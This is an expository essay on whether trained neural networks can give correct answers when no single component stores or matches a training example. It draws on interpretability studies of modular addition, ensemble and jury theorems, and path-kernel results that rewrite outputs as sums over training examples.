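# Whether a learned system can be right when none of its parts matches anything it was trained on

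## What it means for a part to match training experience

An artificial neural network is a computer program that computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the program's answers fit a collection of examples. Each answer combines many small contributions, hundreds in a toy network and millions in a language model, and it can be correct for a question that was not in the examples. Whether it can be correct when no single contribution matches anything in the training data depends on what "match" means, because the word has several senses and a contribution can match the data in one sense but not another.

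In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a case small enough to inspect closely. They trained a network to do modular addition on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 plus 90 makes 27. They used 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs for training and held back the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the network gave the right sum for nearly all the pairs it had never trained on.

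None of its 512 neurons, the small units that do much of the computation, appears to hold such a sum. One neuron's activity follows a wave that repeats 42 times as either number runs from 0 to 112, so it is high for many pairs with different sums. A wave pattern of this kind accounts for over 85% of the variation in 433 of the neurons. The other 79 fit less well and might conceivably hold the missing sums. To check what the network relied on, Nanda and colleagues broke its final scores down into 12,769 wave components and deleted all but 40. Any extra score for one particular pair would be spread thinly over all 12,769, so the deletion would remove almost all of it. The network's error fell by 70% after the deletion.

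### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and usually passes the total through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with the input. Neurons that receive the same incoming numbers form a layer, and each layer passes its activations to the next.

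Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also contain attention heads. A head moves information between positions in the input. For each position, it computes how much to draw from the others and adds the resulting mixture to what is already there. The addition network has three positions, one for each number and one for an equals sign. Its four heads carry information about the two numbers to the equals sign, where the network produces its answer.

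At the end the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. Contributions to the logits simply add up. In a transformer every head and every layer of neurons adds its output to a running total, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, set out. For the addition network the sum is short enough to write down:

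logits(a, b) ≈ n₁(a, b)·v₁ + n₂(a, b)·v₂ + … + n₅₁₂(a, b)·v₅₁₂

Here n₁(a, b) is the activation of neuron 1 for the pair (a, b), and v₁ is a fixed list of 113 numbers, one for each possible answer. Each neuron's contribution to the logits can therefore be calculated exactly. In larger networks, a rescaling step before the logits makes this calculation approximate.

Here, "component" means any part of a network that researchers can examine or switch off separately, whether a neuron, an attention head, or a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many activations). A circuit is a subset of components that together account for most of a network's behaviour on one task. The combined output is the network's answer after all components have contributed.

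### How training leaves its mark

Training goes through the examples repeatedly, each time shifting the weights in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. *Learning in PDP Models*, a handbook chapter on the networks of the 1980s, has an example one can follow by hand. Four input units, each at +1 or −1, feed one output unit, and all four weights start at 0. The learning rule changes each weight by 0.25 × error × input.

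The correct output for the first example is +1. The network produces 0, so the error is 1 and each weight moves by 0.25, up if its input is positive and down if it is negative. The correct output for the second example is also +1, and the network again produces 0. All the inputs are +1 this time, so every weight moves up by 0.25. The weights are now 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Both examples changed the two weights that are back at zero, but you can't tell from the four numbers which example made which change. After one round of all four examples, the network is right only on the last one, but after twenty rounds it is very close to right on all of them.

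Larger networks apply the same principle across many layers. They also often combine corrections from many examples in one training step. The addition network, for instance, combined those from all of its roughly 3,800 training pairs at each step.

### Held-out tests and ablation

The pairs that Nanda and colleagues kept back are held-out inputs. A correct answer on a held-out input cannot be a repetition of an answer from training, provided the input really is new. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this condition fails. It describes a simpler network trained on 75% of the pairs. At the stage when the network had fitted its training pairs, it was also right on held-out pairs (x, y) whose mirror image (y, x) had been in training, and wrong on the rest. The network first adds the codes for the two numbers, so (x, y) and (y,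 x) are the same input to it. Mirror images cannot explain the result of Nanda and colleagues, because when a random 30% of the pairs are used for training, about seven in ten held-out pairs have a mirror image that is also held out.

A language model's web-scale training corpus may contain a copy of the test, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy can inflate a score. They also point out that two networks can behave identically while performing very different computations. A held-out test therefore provides evidence about the combined output but little about the components that produce it.

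In ablation, researchers switch a component off, or replace its activity with an average, and measure what changes. They usually measure the loss, an error score that falls as the network gives the right answer more probability. In the addition network, Nanda and colleagues ablated a connection that bypasses the neurons. Setting it to zero raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091, and setting it to its average raised the loss to 0.00000073. Accuracy stayed the same both times. When they removed ten directions in activation space that carry the wave patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

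Ablation shows that a network relies on a component, but not what the component contains. If removing a neuron spoils one answer, the neuron might store that answer, or it might supply one of many contributions the answer depends on. Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss (the "hydra effect").

### Three senses of matching

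Read literally, the question is trivial, because no part of any network is identical to anything it was trained on. A training example is an input with its right answer, such as 50 and 90 with the answer 27, while a neuron is a formula that turns incoming numbers into one number. Even a network that has memorised its training set and can do nothing else has no part that matches in this sense. Three other readings do distinguish between networks, and experiments can test them.

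A component *stores an example* if it responds to only one training input and promotes that input's answer. A neuron that was active only for the pair (50, 90) and raised the logit of its answer, 27, would be a clear case. To look for such neurons, researchers record each neuron's activation on every input.

A component can store a training example and still be wrong. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies modular addition with some labels randomly corrupted. If 50 plus 90 were labelled 31, for example, a neuron that stored that example would push the output toward the wrong sum. A whole network can also retain its examples while no component stores one. The addition network spent its first 1,400 passes memorising, answering well on the training pairs and poorly on others. Those results describe the network's combined output, so they don't show whether any single neuron stored any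 single pair.

A component is *correct alone* if its contribution, taken by itself, ranks the right answer first. *Learning in PDP Models* describes a network in which three components do this without storing an example. Four inputs again feed one output, and the network is trained on two examples. The input + + + + should give a positive output, and − − − + should give a negative one. Training produces the weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Each of the first three connections contributes +1/3 to the first output and −1/3 to the second, so its sign is correct for both. None of them stores either example, since each responds equally strongly to both.

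The neurons of the addition network do much worse. A ReLU activation is never negative, so in the formula above a neuron can only scale its fixed list of 113 numbers up or down. The same answer therefore ranks first for every question. Each answer is right for one pair in 113, so no neuron alone can be correct more often than that.

The answer changes if the parts are groups of neurons rather than single neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that neurons sharing a wave frequency jointly add a wave to the logits, and in the idealised version of the algorithm this wave peaks exactly at the right sum. The group would then be correct by itself, although none of its neurons is. Its margin would be small, because the second-highest answer on a single wave scores only about 0.15% below the peak, and small imperfections could reverse the order. Anyone claiming that no part is right by itself therefore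 has to specify how finely they are dividing the network.

A component or an output *traces to an example* if it depends causally on a few identifiable training examples. The direct test is to remove those examples, retrain the system and see what changes. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if one example had more or less weight in training.

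An output can sometimes be traced to a single training example even when no weight stores that example alone. The Hebb rule, an early learning rule, increases each weight by the product of the activities at its two ends. Suppose a network learns by this rule to give a different output pattern for each of the four inputs (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Each weight is then the sum of four terms of equal size, one from each example. Any two of these inputs have a dot product of zero, so the equations in *Learning in PDP Models* imply that when one input is presented again, the contributions from the other three examples cancel. The output therefore depends only on the example with that input. If that example had been left out of training, the output would be zero, and the responses to the other three inputs would be unchanged.

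Dissecting the addition network does not show whether its parts can be traced to its training data, because a study of finished weights does not vary the training set. Methods that attribute behaviour to training data have the opposite limitation. Barez and colleagues note that these methods generally ignore the internal computation, so they can find the examples that influenced an answer without finding any component that stores them.

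### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

An older dispute about brains and their models concerned concepts rather than examples. One side of it was the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. The idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). The best-known real candidate, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

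The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, worked out the alternative. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described memory in terms of patterns of activation over many units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. They granted that this is easy to understand and build, because the machine's structure mirrors that of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns of many entities.

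Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, also from 1986, explains how this lets a network generalise without any further mechanism. When training changes the weights to add knowledge about one concept, the change also affects concepts with similar patterns. In earlier demonstrations the experimenter had picked suitably similar patterns by hand, but Hinton's network formed its own from a set of propositions.

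Neurons in trained networks largely fit the distributed picture. Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which many researchers attribute to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. But this does not settle whether components match training examples. A grandmother cell would respond to a new photograph of the grandmother, so it would represent a concept locally without storing any example. Conversely, the Hebbian network with four inputs is a distributed memory that retains every example. The connectionist argument does matter for tracing components back to examples. If each example also changes what the network does with everything similar, most components will probably depend slightly on very many examples, and there may be no short list of examples responsible for a given component.

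### Which evidence can test which sense

| Kind of evidence | Storing an example | Being correct alone | Tracing to an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems on combining inaccurate parts | No | Yes, under the theorem's assumptions | No |
| Theorems that rewrite an output as a sum over training examples | No | No | Yes, for the combined output |
| Small networks taken apart neuron by neuron | Yes, over every possible input | Yes | Only with retraining on altered data |
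| Dissections of language models | In part, over a sample of inputs | Yes | No |
| Experiments that withhold training data | Only by ruling out a copy of what was withheld | No | Yes, for the withheld group as a whole |
| Methods that trace behaviour to data | No | No | Yes, usually as an estimate |

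## Theorems on how inaccurate parts can add up to an accurate whole

Several theorems give conditions under which a combined output is accurate even when its parts are not. They concern how often or how badly the parts err, so they apply to only one of the three senses of matching, namely whether a part is correct on its own.

### Averages

Suppose three parts estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and their answers are 4, 9 and 17. All three are wrong, but the average is exactly 10. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how much averaging helps in general. Write f for the true value, Vᵢ for the answer of part i, and V̄ for the average answer. Each part's error then splits in two:

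Vᵢ − f = (Vᵢ − V̄) + (V̄ − f)

Now square both sides and average over the parts. The cross term, 2(Vᵢ − V̄)(V̄ − f), drops out because deviations from an average always cancel. Rearranging what is left gives:

(V̄ − f)² = average of (Vᵢ − f)² − average of (Vᵢ − V̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the parts' average squared error minus the spread of their answers around that average. In the example, the squared errors are 36, 1 and 49, which average 28.67. The spread is also 28.67 because the average answer equals the true value, so the combined squared error is 0. If the third answer were 14, the average answer would be 9. The parts' average squared error would be 17.67 and their spread 16.67, leaving a combined squared error of 1.

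This is algebra, so it holds wherever the answers came from. It also holds for weighted averages, as long as the weights sum to one. Since the spread is never negative, the error of the average is never larger than the average error of the parts. But the average can be worse than the best part. If the right answer is 10, for example, answers of 10, 13 and 16 average 13.

Disagreement among the parts helps only if they don't lose too much accuracy as a result. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples. In one version they withheld a different 40 examples from each network, which should make the networks disagree more but leaves each with less to learn from. The combined error was the same as when every network had all 200. They reported that in other set-ups either version could have the lower error.

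A neural network adds its parts' contributions instead of averaging them, but the identity still applies if each part is judged by its contribution multiplied by the number of parts. A sum of 512 contributions, for example, is the average of the same contributions after each is multiplied by 512.

A similar result holds for probabilities. *Combining Predictors* describes an ensemble method, developed with Krogh, that multiplies the parts' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result to total one. This amounts to averaging logits. The ensemble's error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, equals the parts' average error minus their spread, as with squared error.

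*Combining Predictors* also contains a proof that only one family of error measures splits in this way. Counting right and wrong answers gives no such guarantee. Suppose three parts answer three yes-or-no questions, and each part is right on only one question, a different one for each. Every part is right a third of the time, but each question gets two wrong answers, so the majority is never right.

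### Votes

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives conditions under which a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter. The conditions are that there are two possible answers, that voters err independently, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

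If three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The number of correct votes averages 60.6 and typically varies by about 5, so it rarely drops below the 51 needed to win. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

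When there are more than two possible answers, voters who are each wrong most of the time can still elect the right one, because it only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. For example, suppose 1,000 independent voters add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Each voter names the right sum 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 112 wrong sums at random. About 100 voters name the right sum and about 8 name each wrong one, so the right sum wins almost every time.

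Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, observed a milder case with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. He sampled its answers to arithmetic problems up to 64 times and took the most common one. When the sampling was very random, a single answer was right 47% of the time and the vote 63%. The wrong answers were scattered over many values, so they seldom outvoted the right one. This small experiment, from a single-author preprint, shows that such votes can succeed in practice. It is not evidence about the components inside the model, because the voters were repeated runs of the whole model.

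A vote of this kind could not work among the single neurons of the addition network, because each neuron ranks the same answer first for every input. Adding scores is more flexible than counting top answers, because a part's second-ranked answer also counts. Suppose one part gives the answers A, B and C the logits 4, 5 and 0, and another gives them 4, 0 and 5. The first part ranks B highest and the second ranks C highest, but the totals are 8, 5 and 5, so A wins.

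### What shared errors cost

The jury theorem relies heavily on voters being independent. If each voter is right 60% of the time and they all copy one another, the majority is also right 60% of the time, however many voters there are. Most real cases fall between copying and independence, and the effect of this partial dependence on an average is easy to calculate.

Suppose each of n parts has an error that averages zero and has variance s², and the errors of any two parts have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², and taking the average divides the total by n²:

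variance of the average = (n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding parts shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, so the variance never falls below r·s². With a correlation of 0.1, averaging ten parts reduces the variance to 19% of a single part's, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 10.1%, just above the 10% limit. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all parts share. If every part is too high by 2 on average, so is their average.

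Ferreira expresses the same limit as an effective number of voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. By his approximation, a correlation of r = 0.1 makes the 101 voters in the jury example equivalent to about nine independent ones. Their majority is then right about 73% of the time instead of 98%.

His measurements suggest that copies of one language model are much more alike than this. With no randomness in the sampling, every copy gave the same answer, so the correlation was 1. As he raised the randomness, the correlation fell from about 0.82 to 0.37, and adding voters kept helping for longer. A model of 3 billion parameters was somewhat more accurate than the smaller one on an arithmetic test (43% against 37%), but the errors of its copies were more correlated (0.92 against 0.58). By the formula, even an unlimited number of copies of the larger model would be equivalent to only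 1.1 independent voters.

The floor matters only when errors tend to go in the same direction. The errors in the first example were −6, −1 and +7, which cancel exactly. The errors of n parts cancel perfectly when every pair has a correlation of −1/(n − 1). Some methods, such as negative correlation learning, deliberately train the members of an ensemble to err in different directions so that their errors cancel. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* shows that negative correlation learning exploits the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby.

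The components of a single network learn together from the error of their combined output, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Training might give many of them the same fault, or it might shape them to offset one another's faults. The formula gives the consequence of either outcome once someone has measured the correlation, but it does not predict which will occur.

### Boosting

Parts that aren't independent can also do as well as independent voters if each one learns to make up for the others' errors. Robert Schapire proved this in 1990 for questions with two possible answers. A weak learner is a procedure that reliably finds rules slightly better than a coin toss. Schapire showed how to turn any weak learner into a strong learner, whose error can be made as small as one likes.

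The basic step uses three rules:

1. The first rule learns from the original examples.
2. The second learns from a reweighted mixture in which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so it has to find something the first one missed.
3. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree.

The three rules then vote. If each rule has an error rate of at most e on the mixture it learned from, the majority vote has an error rate of at most 3e² − 2e³ on the original examples. This bound equals the error rate of a majority vote by three independent voters who each have error rate e. For e = 40%, the bound is 35.2%, which matches the 64.8% success rate of the three jurors above.

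One step reduces the error only slightly, but the resulting vote can serve as a single rule in the next step. Five steps combine 243 weak rules and cut the error rate from 40% to under 3%. A later method by Freund and Schapire (1995) is simpler. *ARC-LH* describes it as drawing new training samples with probabilities that depend on which examples the earlier rules got wrong.

Boosting requires a weak learner that beats a coin toss by a fixed margin on every possible weighting of the examples, including those that consist entirely of hard cases. A learner that is right 60% of the time overall but no better than a coin toss on some group of inputs does not qualify, because boosting would soon train it on that group alone. But an individual rule learned only from hard cases may do worse than a coin toss on the original mixture and still improve the vote.

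Ordinary neural network training adjusts all the weights together and never requires any single component to do better than chance, so Schapire's guarantee does not apply to the components.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, applied majority votes to circuits built from simple logic gates, each of which gives the wrong output with some fixed probability. These faults accumulate in a long calculation. If each of 100 steps independently fails 1% of the time, the chance that all 100 succeed is only about 37%.

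The remedy is to run several copies of the calculation and let them vote along the way, before the faults pile up. Suppose three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability h, independently of one another. A majority gate outputs whatever at least two of them agree on, but the gate itself fails with probability g. Its output is then wrong with probability

g + (1 − 2g)(3h² − 2h³)

If a majority gate fails 1% of the time and each of its three inputs is wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs feed another majority gate, its output is wrong 1.4% of the time. Further stages bring the error rate close to 1% but never below it, because the last gate itself fails 1% of the time.

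Von Neumann's method sends each signal along a bundle of wires and takes the value that most of them carry. Enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero, according to the summary of his result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018).

The gates must be fairly reliable to begin with. In the formula above, voting stops helping once a gate fails more than one time in six. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network models, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

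The theorem is therefore about parts that are nearly always right and occasionally fail at random. A component of a trained network, by contrast, usually gives the same output for the same input, so if it pushes toward a wrong answer on one input, it will do so every time it receives that input.

### Networks of parts that see only some of the input

In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) studied a network of simple statistical models, or "agents". Unlike Condorcet's voters, who all consider the whole question, each agent receives only some of the input variables, together with the predictions of the agents that feed into it. It fits the linear formula that best predicts the true value from these inputs, passes on only its prediction, and then stays fixed. The benchmark is the best linear formula that uses all the variables at once.

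Agents can see every variable between them and still fail to find the exact answer. Let y and x₁ be independent random quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x₂ = y − x₁. Anyone who sees both x₁ and x₂ can recover y exactly by adding them. Suppose two agents act in a line, the first seeing x₁ and the second x₂. The first predicts 0 every time because x₁ alone carries no information about y. The second therefore receives no information about x₁ and can't get its average squared error below 1/2. If the order is reversed, the chain recovers y exactly, because the first agent predicts x₂/2 and the second doubles this and adds x₁.

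A long chain solves the problem by presenting the variables repeatedly. Kearns and colleagues assume that any M consecutive agents together see all the variables, and that the variables and the benchmark's coefficients are bounded. Under these conditions, the last agent's error approaches the benchmark's as the chain grows.

The proof begins with the fact that error never rises along the chain, because an agent can always copy the prediction it receives. Error also can't keep falling by large amounts, so a long chain must contain a stretch of M agents over which it hardly falls at all. The predictions within that stretch are almost identical, because the average squared difference between two successive predictions equals the drop in error. Each agent's remaining error is uncorrelated with the variables that agent sees. Since the agents in the stretch nearly agree, the last agent's remaining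 error is nearly uncorrelated with every variable, so no linear formula could improve much on its prediction.

Kearns and colleagues showed that the excess error over the benchmark shrinks at least as fast as M/√D, where D is the number of agents in the chain. In *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026), Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues improved this bound to M²/D and proved that no better general guarantee is possible. In the worst case, the excess error stays above a fixed level until the chain has about M² agents, which is roughly 100 if the agents see ten variables one at a time in rotation.

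Adding agents cannot make up for too little depth. For any depth D, Kearns and colleagues constructed a problem that the benchmark solves perfectly. If each agent sees one variable and no chain in the network is longer than D, no agent gets its error on that problem below 1/(D + 1), however many agents there are. A central agent that collects predictions from many others can therefore fail even if those others together see every variable.

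Whether a network can match the benchmark exactly also depends on how many predictions each agent receives. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* that if each agent sees one variable and receives one prediction, no finite depth guarantees an exact match on every problem with three or more variables. If each agent receives two predictions, a suitable network of finite depth does guarantee it.

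Chains of agents did better on real data than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues built chains of 50 agents to predict wine quality from 11 variables and household energy use from 26, giving each agent a random 10% to 50% of the variables. The chains converged to the benchmark in every case except the energy data with 10% of the variables per agent.

The theorem shows that the final agent in such a chain can become accurate by building on inaccurate agents, without seeing all the input itself. Since that agent is accurate, this is not a case in which every part is wrong. Its accuracy is also measured only against the best linear formula, which may be a poor predictor.

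### From possible to actual

In all these theorems, each part attempts the same task as the whole. Jurors deliver verdicts, and Kearns's agents predict the true value. A neuron has no such task, because training rewards only the combined output. We would therefore have to decide what counts as a neuron's answer before we could call it inaccurate.

A network's success does not show that it meets the conditions of any of these theorems. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds for every network that adds up its contributions, including one that has only memorised its training set. The other results show that certain assumptions lead to accuracy, but a network can be accurate without meeting them. A network of 512 neurons could give right answers because hundreds of them offset one another's errors, or because a small group contributes almost all of the output. The theorems are compatible with both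 explanations, so telling them apart requires measurements on the trained network.

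## Theorems that rewrite an output as a sum over training examples

A network's output might be a blend of training examples even if none of the network's components matches one. This is the most serious theoretical objection to the idea that a network can be right without matching anything in its training data. Several theorems support the objection by rewriting a network's output as a sum with a term for every training example.

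### The linear associator

A linear associator is a network that stores patterns in a single grid of weights. Suppose it stores two patterns of eight entries, where each sign stands for +1 or −1:

A = (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −)

B = (+, −, +, −, +, −, +, −)

Under the Hebb rule, with each pattern serving as both input and output, the grid of weights is W = (AAᵀ + BBᵀ)/8, so the weight from input j to output i is (AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ)/8. Each of the 64 weights is the sum of a term from A and a term from B, so no weight comes from A or B alone. The two terms cancel in 32 of the weights, and the other 32 are +0.25 or −0.25.

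Now give the network x = (+, +, +, +, −, −, +, −), which it has never stored. Its output is

Wx = A(A·x)/8 + B(B·x)/8

The dot product A·x is the number of places where A and x agree minus the number where they differ. A and x agree in seven places and differ in one, so A·x = 6. B and x agree in five and differ in three, so B·x = 2. The output is therefore 0.75A + 0.25B, or (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, −1), which has the same signs as A. The network has corrected the seventh entry, the only one where x differs from A.

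It is hard to tell from the weights alone that the output as a whole is three parts A and one part B. The seventh output has four non-zero contributions, three of −0.25 and one of +0.25, and none of them stores a pattern.

A weighted sum of training answers can also be a correct answer that appears in none of the examples. Suppose a linear network with two inputs is trained to output 5 for (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1). The only weights that fit both examples are 2 and 3, so the network outputs 29 for the new input (4, 7), which is correct if the true rule is 2a + 3b. This output is also a weighted sum of the two training answers, 5.5 × 5 − 1.5 × (−1), because (4, 7) is 5.5 times the first input minus 1.5 times the second.

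### Layers trained by gradient descent

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, applied the same algebra to the linear layers inside larger networks. A linear layer is the weighted-sum part of a layer, before any function such as ReLU. In gradient descent, the step-by-step training described earlier, each training example changes the layer's weights by the product of the layer's input xₜ and an error signal eₜ. The trained layer's output for a new input x is therefore

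Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ

where W₀ holds the weights before training. The formula is exact, and its basic idea dates from work on simpler networks in 1964. As Irie and colleagues put it, nothing is forgotten in this form.

The sum has one term for each time the layer processed a training example. Ten thousand passes through 3,800 examples, roughly the training the addition network received, would produce 38 million terms. The error signals in the sum are corrections to the layer's output, not the answers in the training data. In deeper layers, the inputs xₜ are activations from earlier layers, whose weights were also changing during training. Irie and colleagues also point out that other sums, some much shorter, produce the same weights.

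### Path kernels

This result covers one layer at a time. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a similar claim about whole networks. A kernel machine answers a question by comparing it with stored training examples:

y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

Here K is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are; aᵢ is the weight given to example i; and b is a constant. Domingos concluded that the weights of a deep network are effectively "a superposition of the training examples".

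His measure of similarity uses gradients. The gradient of the output at x is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. The tangent kernel Kₜ(x, xᵢ) measures this at time t as the dot product of the two gradients. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel over the whole of training:

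K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

In a linear network with one output, the gradient is the input, so the tangent kernel is the same dot product that appeared in the associator.

The derivation uses only the chain rule of calculus:

1. With very small steps, gradient descent moves each weight at the rate dwⱼ/dt = −∂L/∂wⱼ, where L is the total loss.
2. The loss is a sum over examples, so this rate is also a sum over examples. Example i contributes −L′ᵢ · ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ, where yᵢ is the output on that example and L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with yᵢ.
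3. As the weights move, the output at a new input x changes at the rate dy/dt = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt).
4. Substituting step 2 into step 3 and grouping the terms by example gives dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ).
5. Adding up these changes over training gives y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, where y₀(x) is the output before training.

An example therefore contributes a lot if the network was badly wrong on it while the network's gradient there was similar to its gradient at x. To write the sum as a kernel machine, Domingos defined aᵢ as the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

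He acknowledged that aᵢ and b then depend on x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence hard to interpret and preferred to stop at step 5. They noted that step 4 is exactly a kernel machine, but one that gives the output's rate of change, and that the finished network adds up many such machines with different kernels.

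### The cost of the approximation

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the gradient changes during each step. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w outputs w²x, w starts at 1, and the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 2. The initial output is 1, so with the loss ½(y − 2)², L′ is −1. The gradient of the output with respect to w is 2w, or 2, at x = 1. A step of size 0.1 raises w by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the output becomes 1.2² = 1.44. Domingos's formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 and so an output of 1.4, which is 0.04 too low.

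With a step of 0.01, the output is 1.0404 and the formula gives 1.04. The error per step is a hundred times smaller, but training takes about ten times as many steps to make the same progress, so the total error falls only about tenfold. Courtois and colleagues proved more generally that the total error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes.

Domingos's proof also assumes that every training step uses all the data, while most networks learn from small random batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to random batches and to several common variants of gradient descent. The extended formula gives the network's average output over the random choice of batches. Its error is proportional to the step size for most methods, and to the square root of the step size for Adam, a widely used method.

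A follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), works out the largest part of what the formula omits. One term compares the gradients again but gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Training on random batches adds another term, which depends on how much the gradients vary between batches and on the curvature of the network's output. Both papers assume smooth networks, so their theorems do not strictly cover networks that use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

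### An exact version

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues removed the error caused by finite steps. They keep each training example's gradient fixed during a step, as gradient descent does, and average the gradient at the new input along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. In the model with one weight, the gradient 2w rises from 2 to 2.4 during the first step, so its average is 2.2. The step contributes 0.1 × 2.2 × 2 = 0.44, which raises the output from 1 to exactly 1.44.

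Adding up all the steps reproduces the trained network exactly, but as a sum of separate kernel machines, one for each step. Merging them into one requires two further conditions. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arranged by setting the last layer's weights to zero. L′ must also stay constant during training. They argue that ordinary classifiers meet this condition if we treat the log probability of each answer as the output. The usual loss is minus the log probability of the right answer, so L′ is always −1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The kernel then reflects the network's progress on an example, because the gradient of the log probability shrinks as the right answer's probability rises.

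In a test with three classes of points in 100 dimensions, the kernel machine matched a small ReLU network to within rounding error. It was harder to match a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, because a single gradient per step was not accurate enough. Bell and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 200 points within each step.

### Whether a sum over examples is a match

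An output can be written as a sum over training examples, as the objection says. But the same derivation works for a network that has only memorised its training set and for one that has learned a general rule, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It also works when y is the activation of a single neuron. If being written as such a sum makes the output a blend of the whole training set, then every neuron's activation is one too, and the output no longer differs from the parts in matching the training data.

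A match would also require a few examples to stand out from the rest. Bell and colleagues examined how much individual training points contributed to the network's output at the centre of each of their three classes. Contributions did not follow distance, so the nearest training points were not necessarily the most important. Some points close to a boundary between classes counted slightly more than others in their class. They concluded that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, based on "a wide aggregation of data". This was a toy problem, and when a language model recites a memorised text, the sum could well be concentrated in far fewer examples.

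A path kernel's measure of similarity depends on the training set, the learning algorithm and the length of training, whereas most kernel machines use a kernel chosen in advance. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) notes this dependence for a closely related kernel.

Guo and colleagues observed the change directly in a network trained to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disk inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point in ordinary distance usually included both classes. As training went on, the 100 training points most similar to it under the tangent kernel increasingly came from one class. Networks trained on MNIST digits and small photographs developed the same pattern.

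If training changes which inputs count as similar, a deep network may discover new representations of its data by changing the kernel. Saying that the network compares a new digit with similar examples does not explain how it came to treat them as similar. This weakens one of Domingos's conclusions. He took his theorem to cast doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations, because they use only the gradients of a function fixed in advance.

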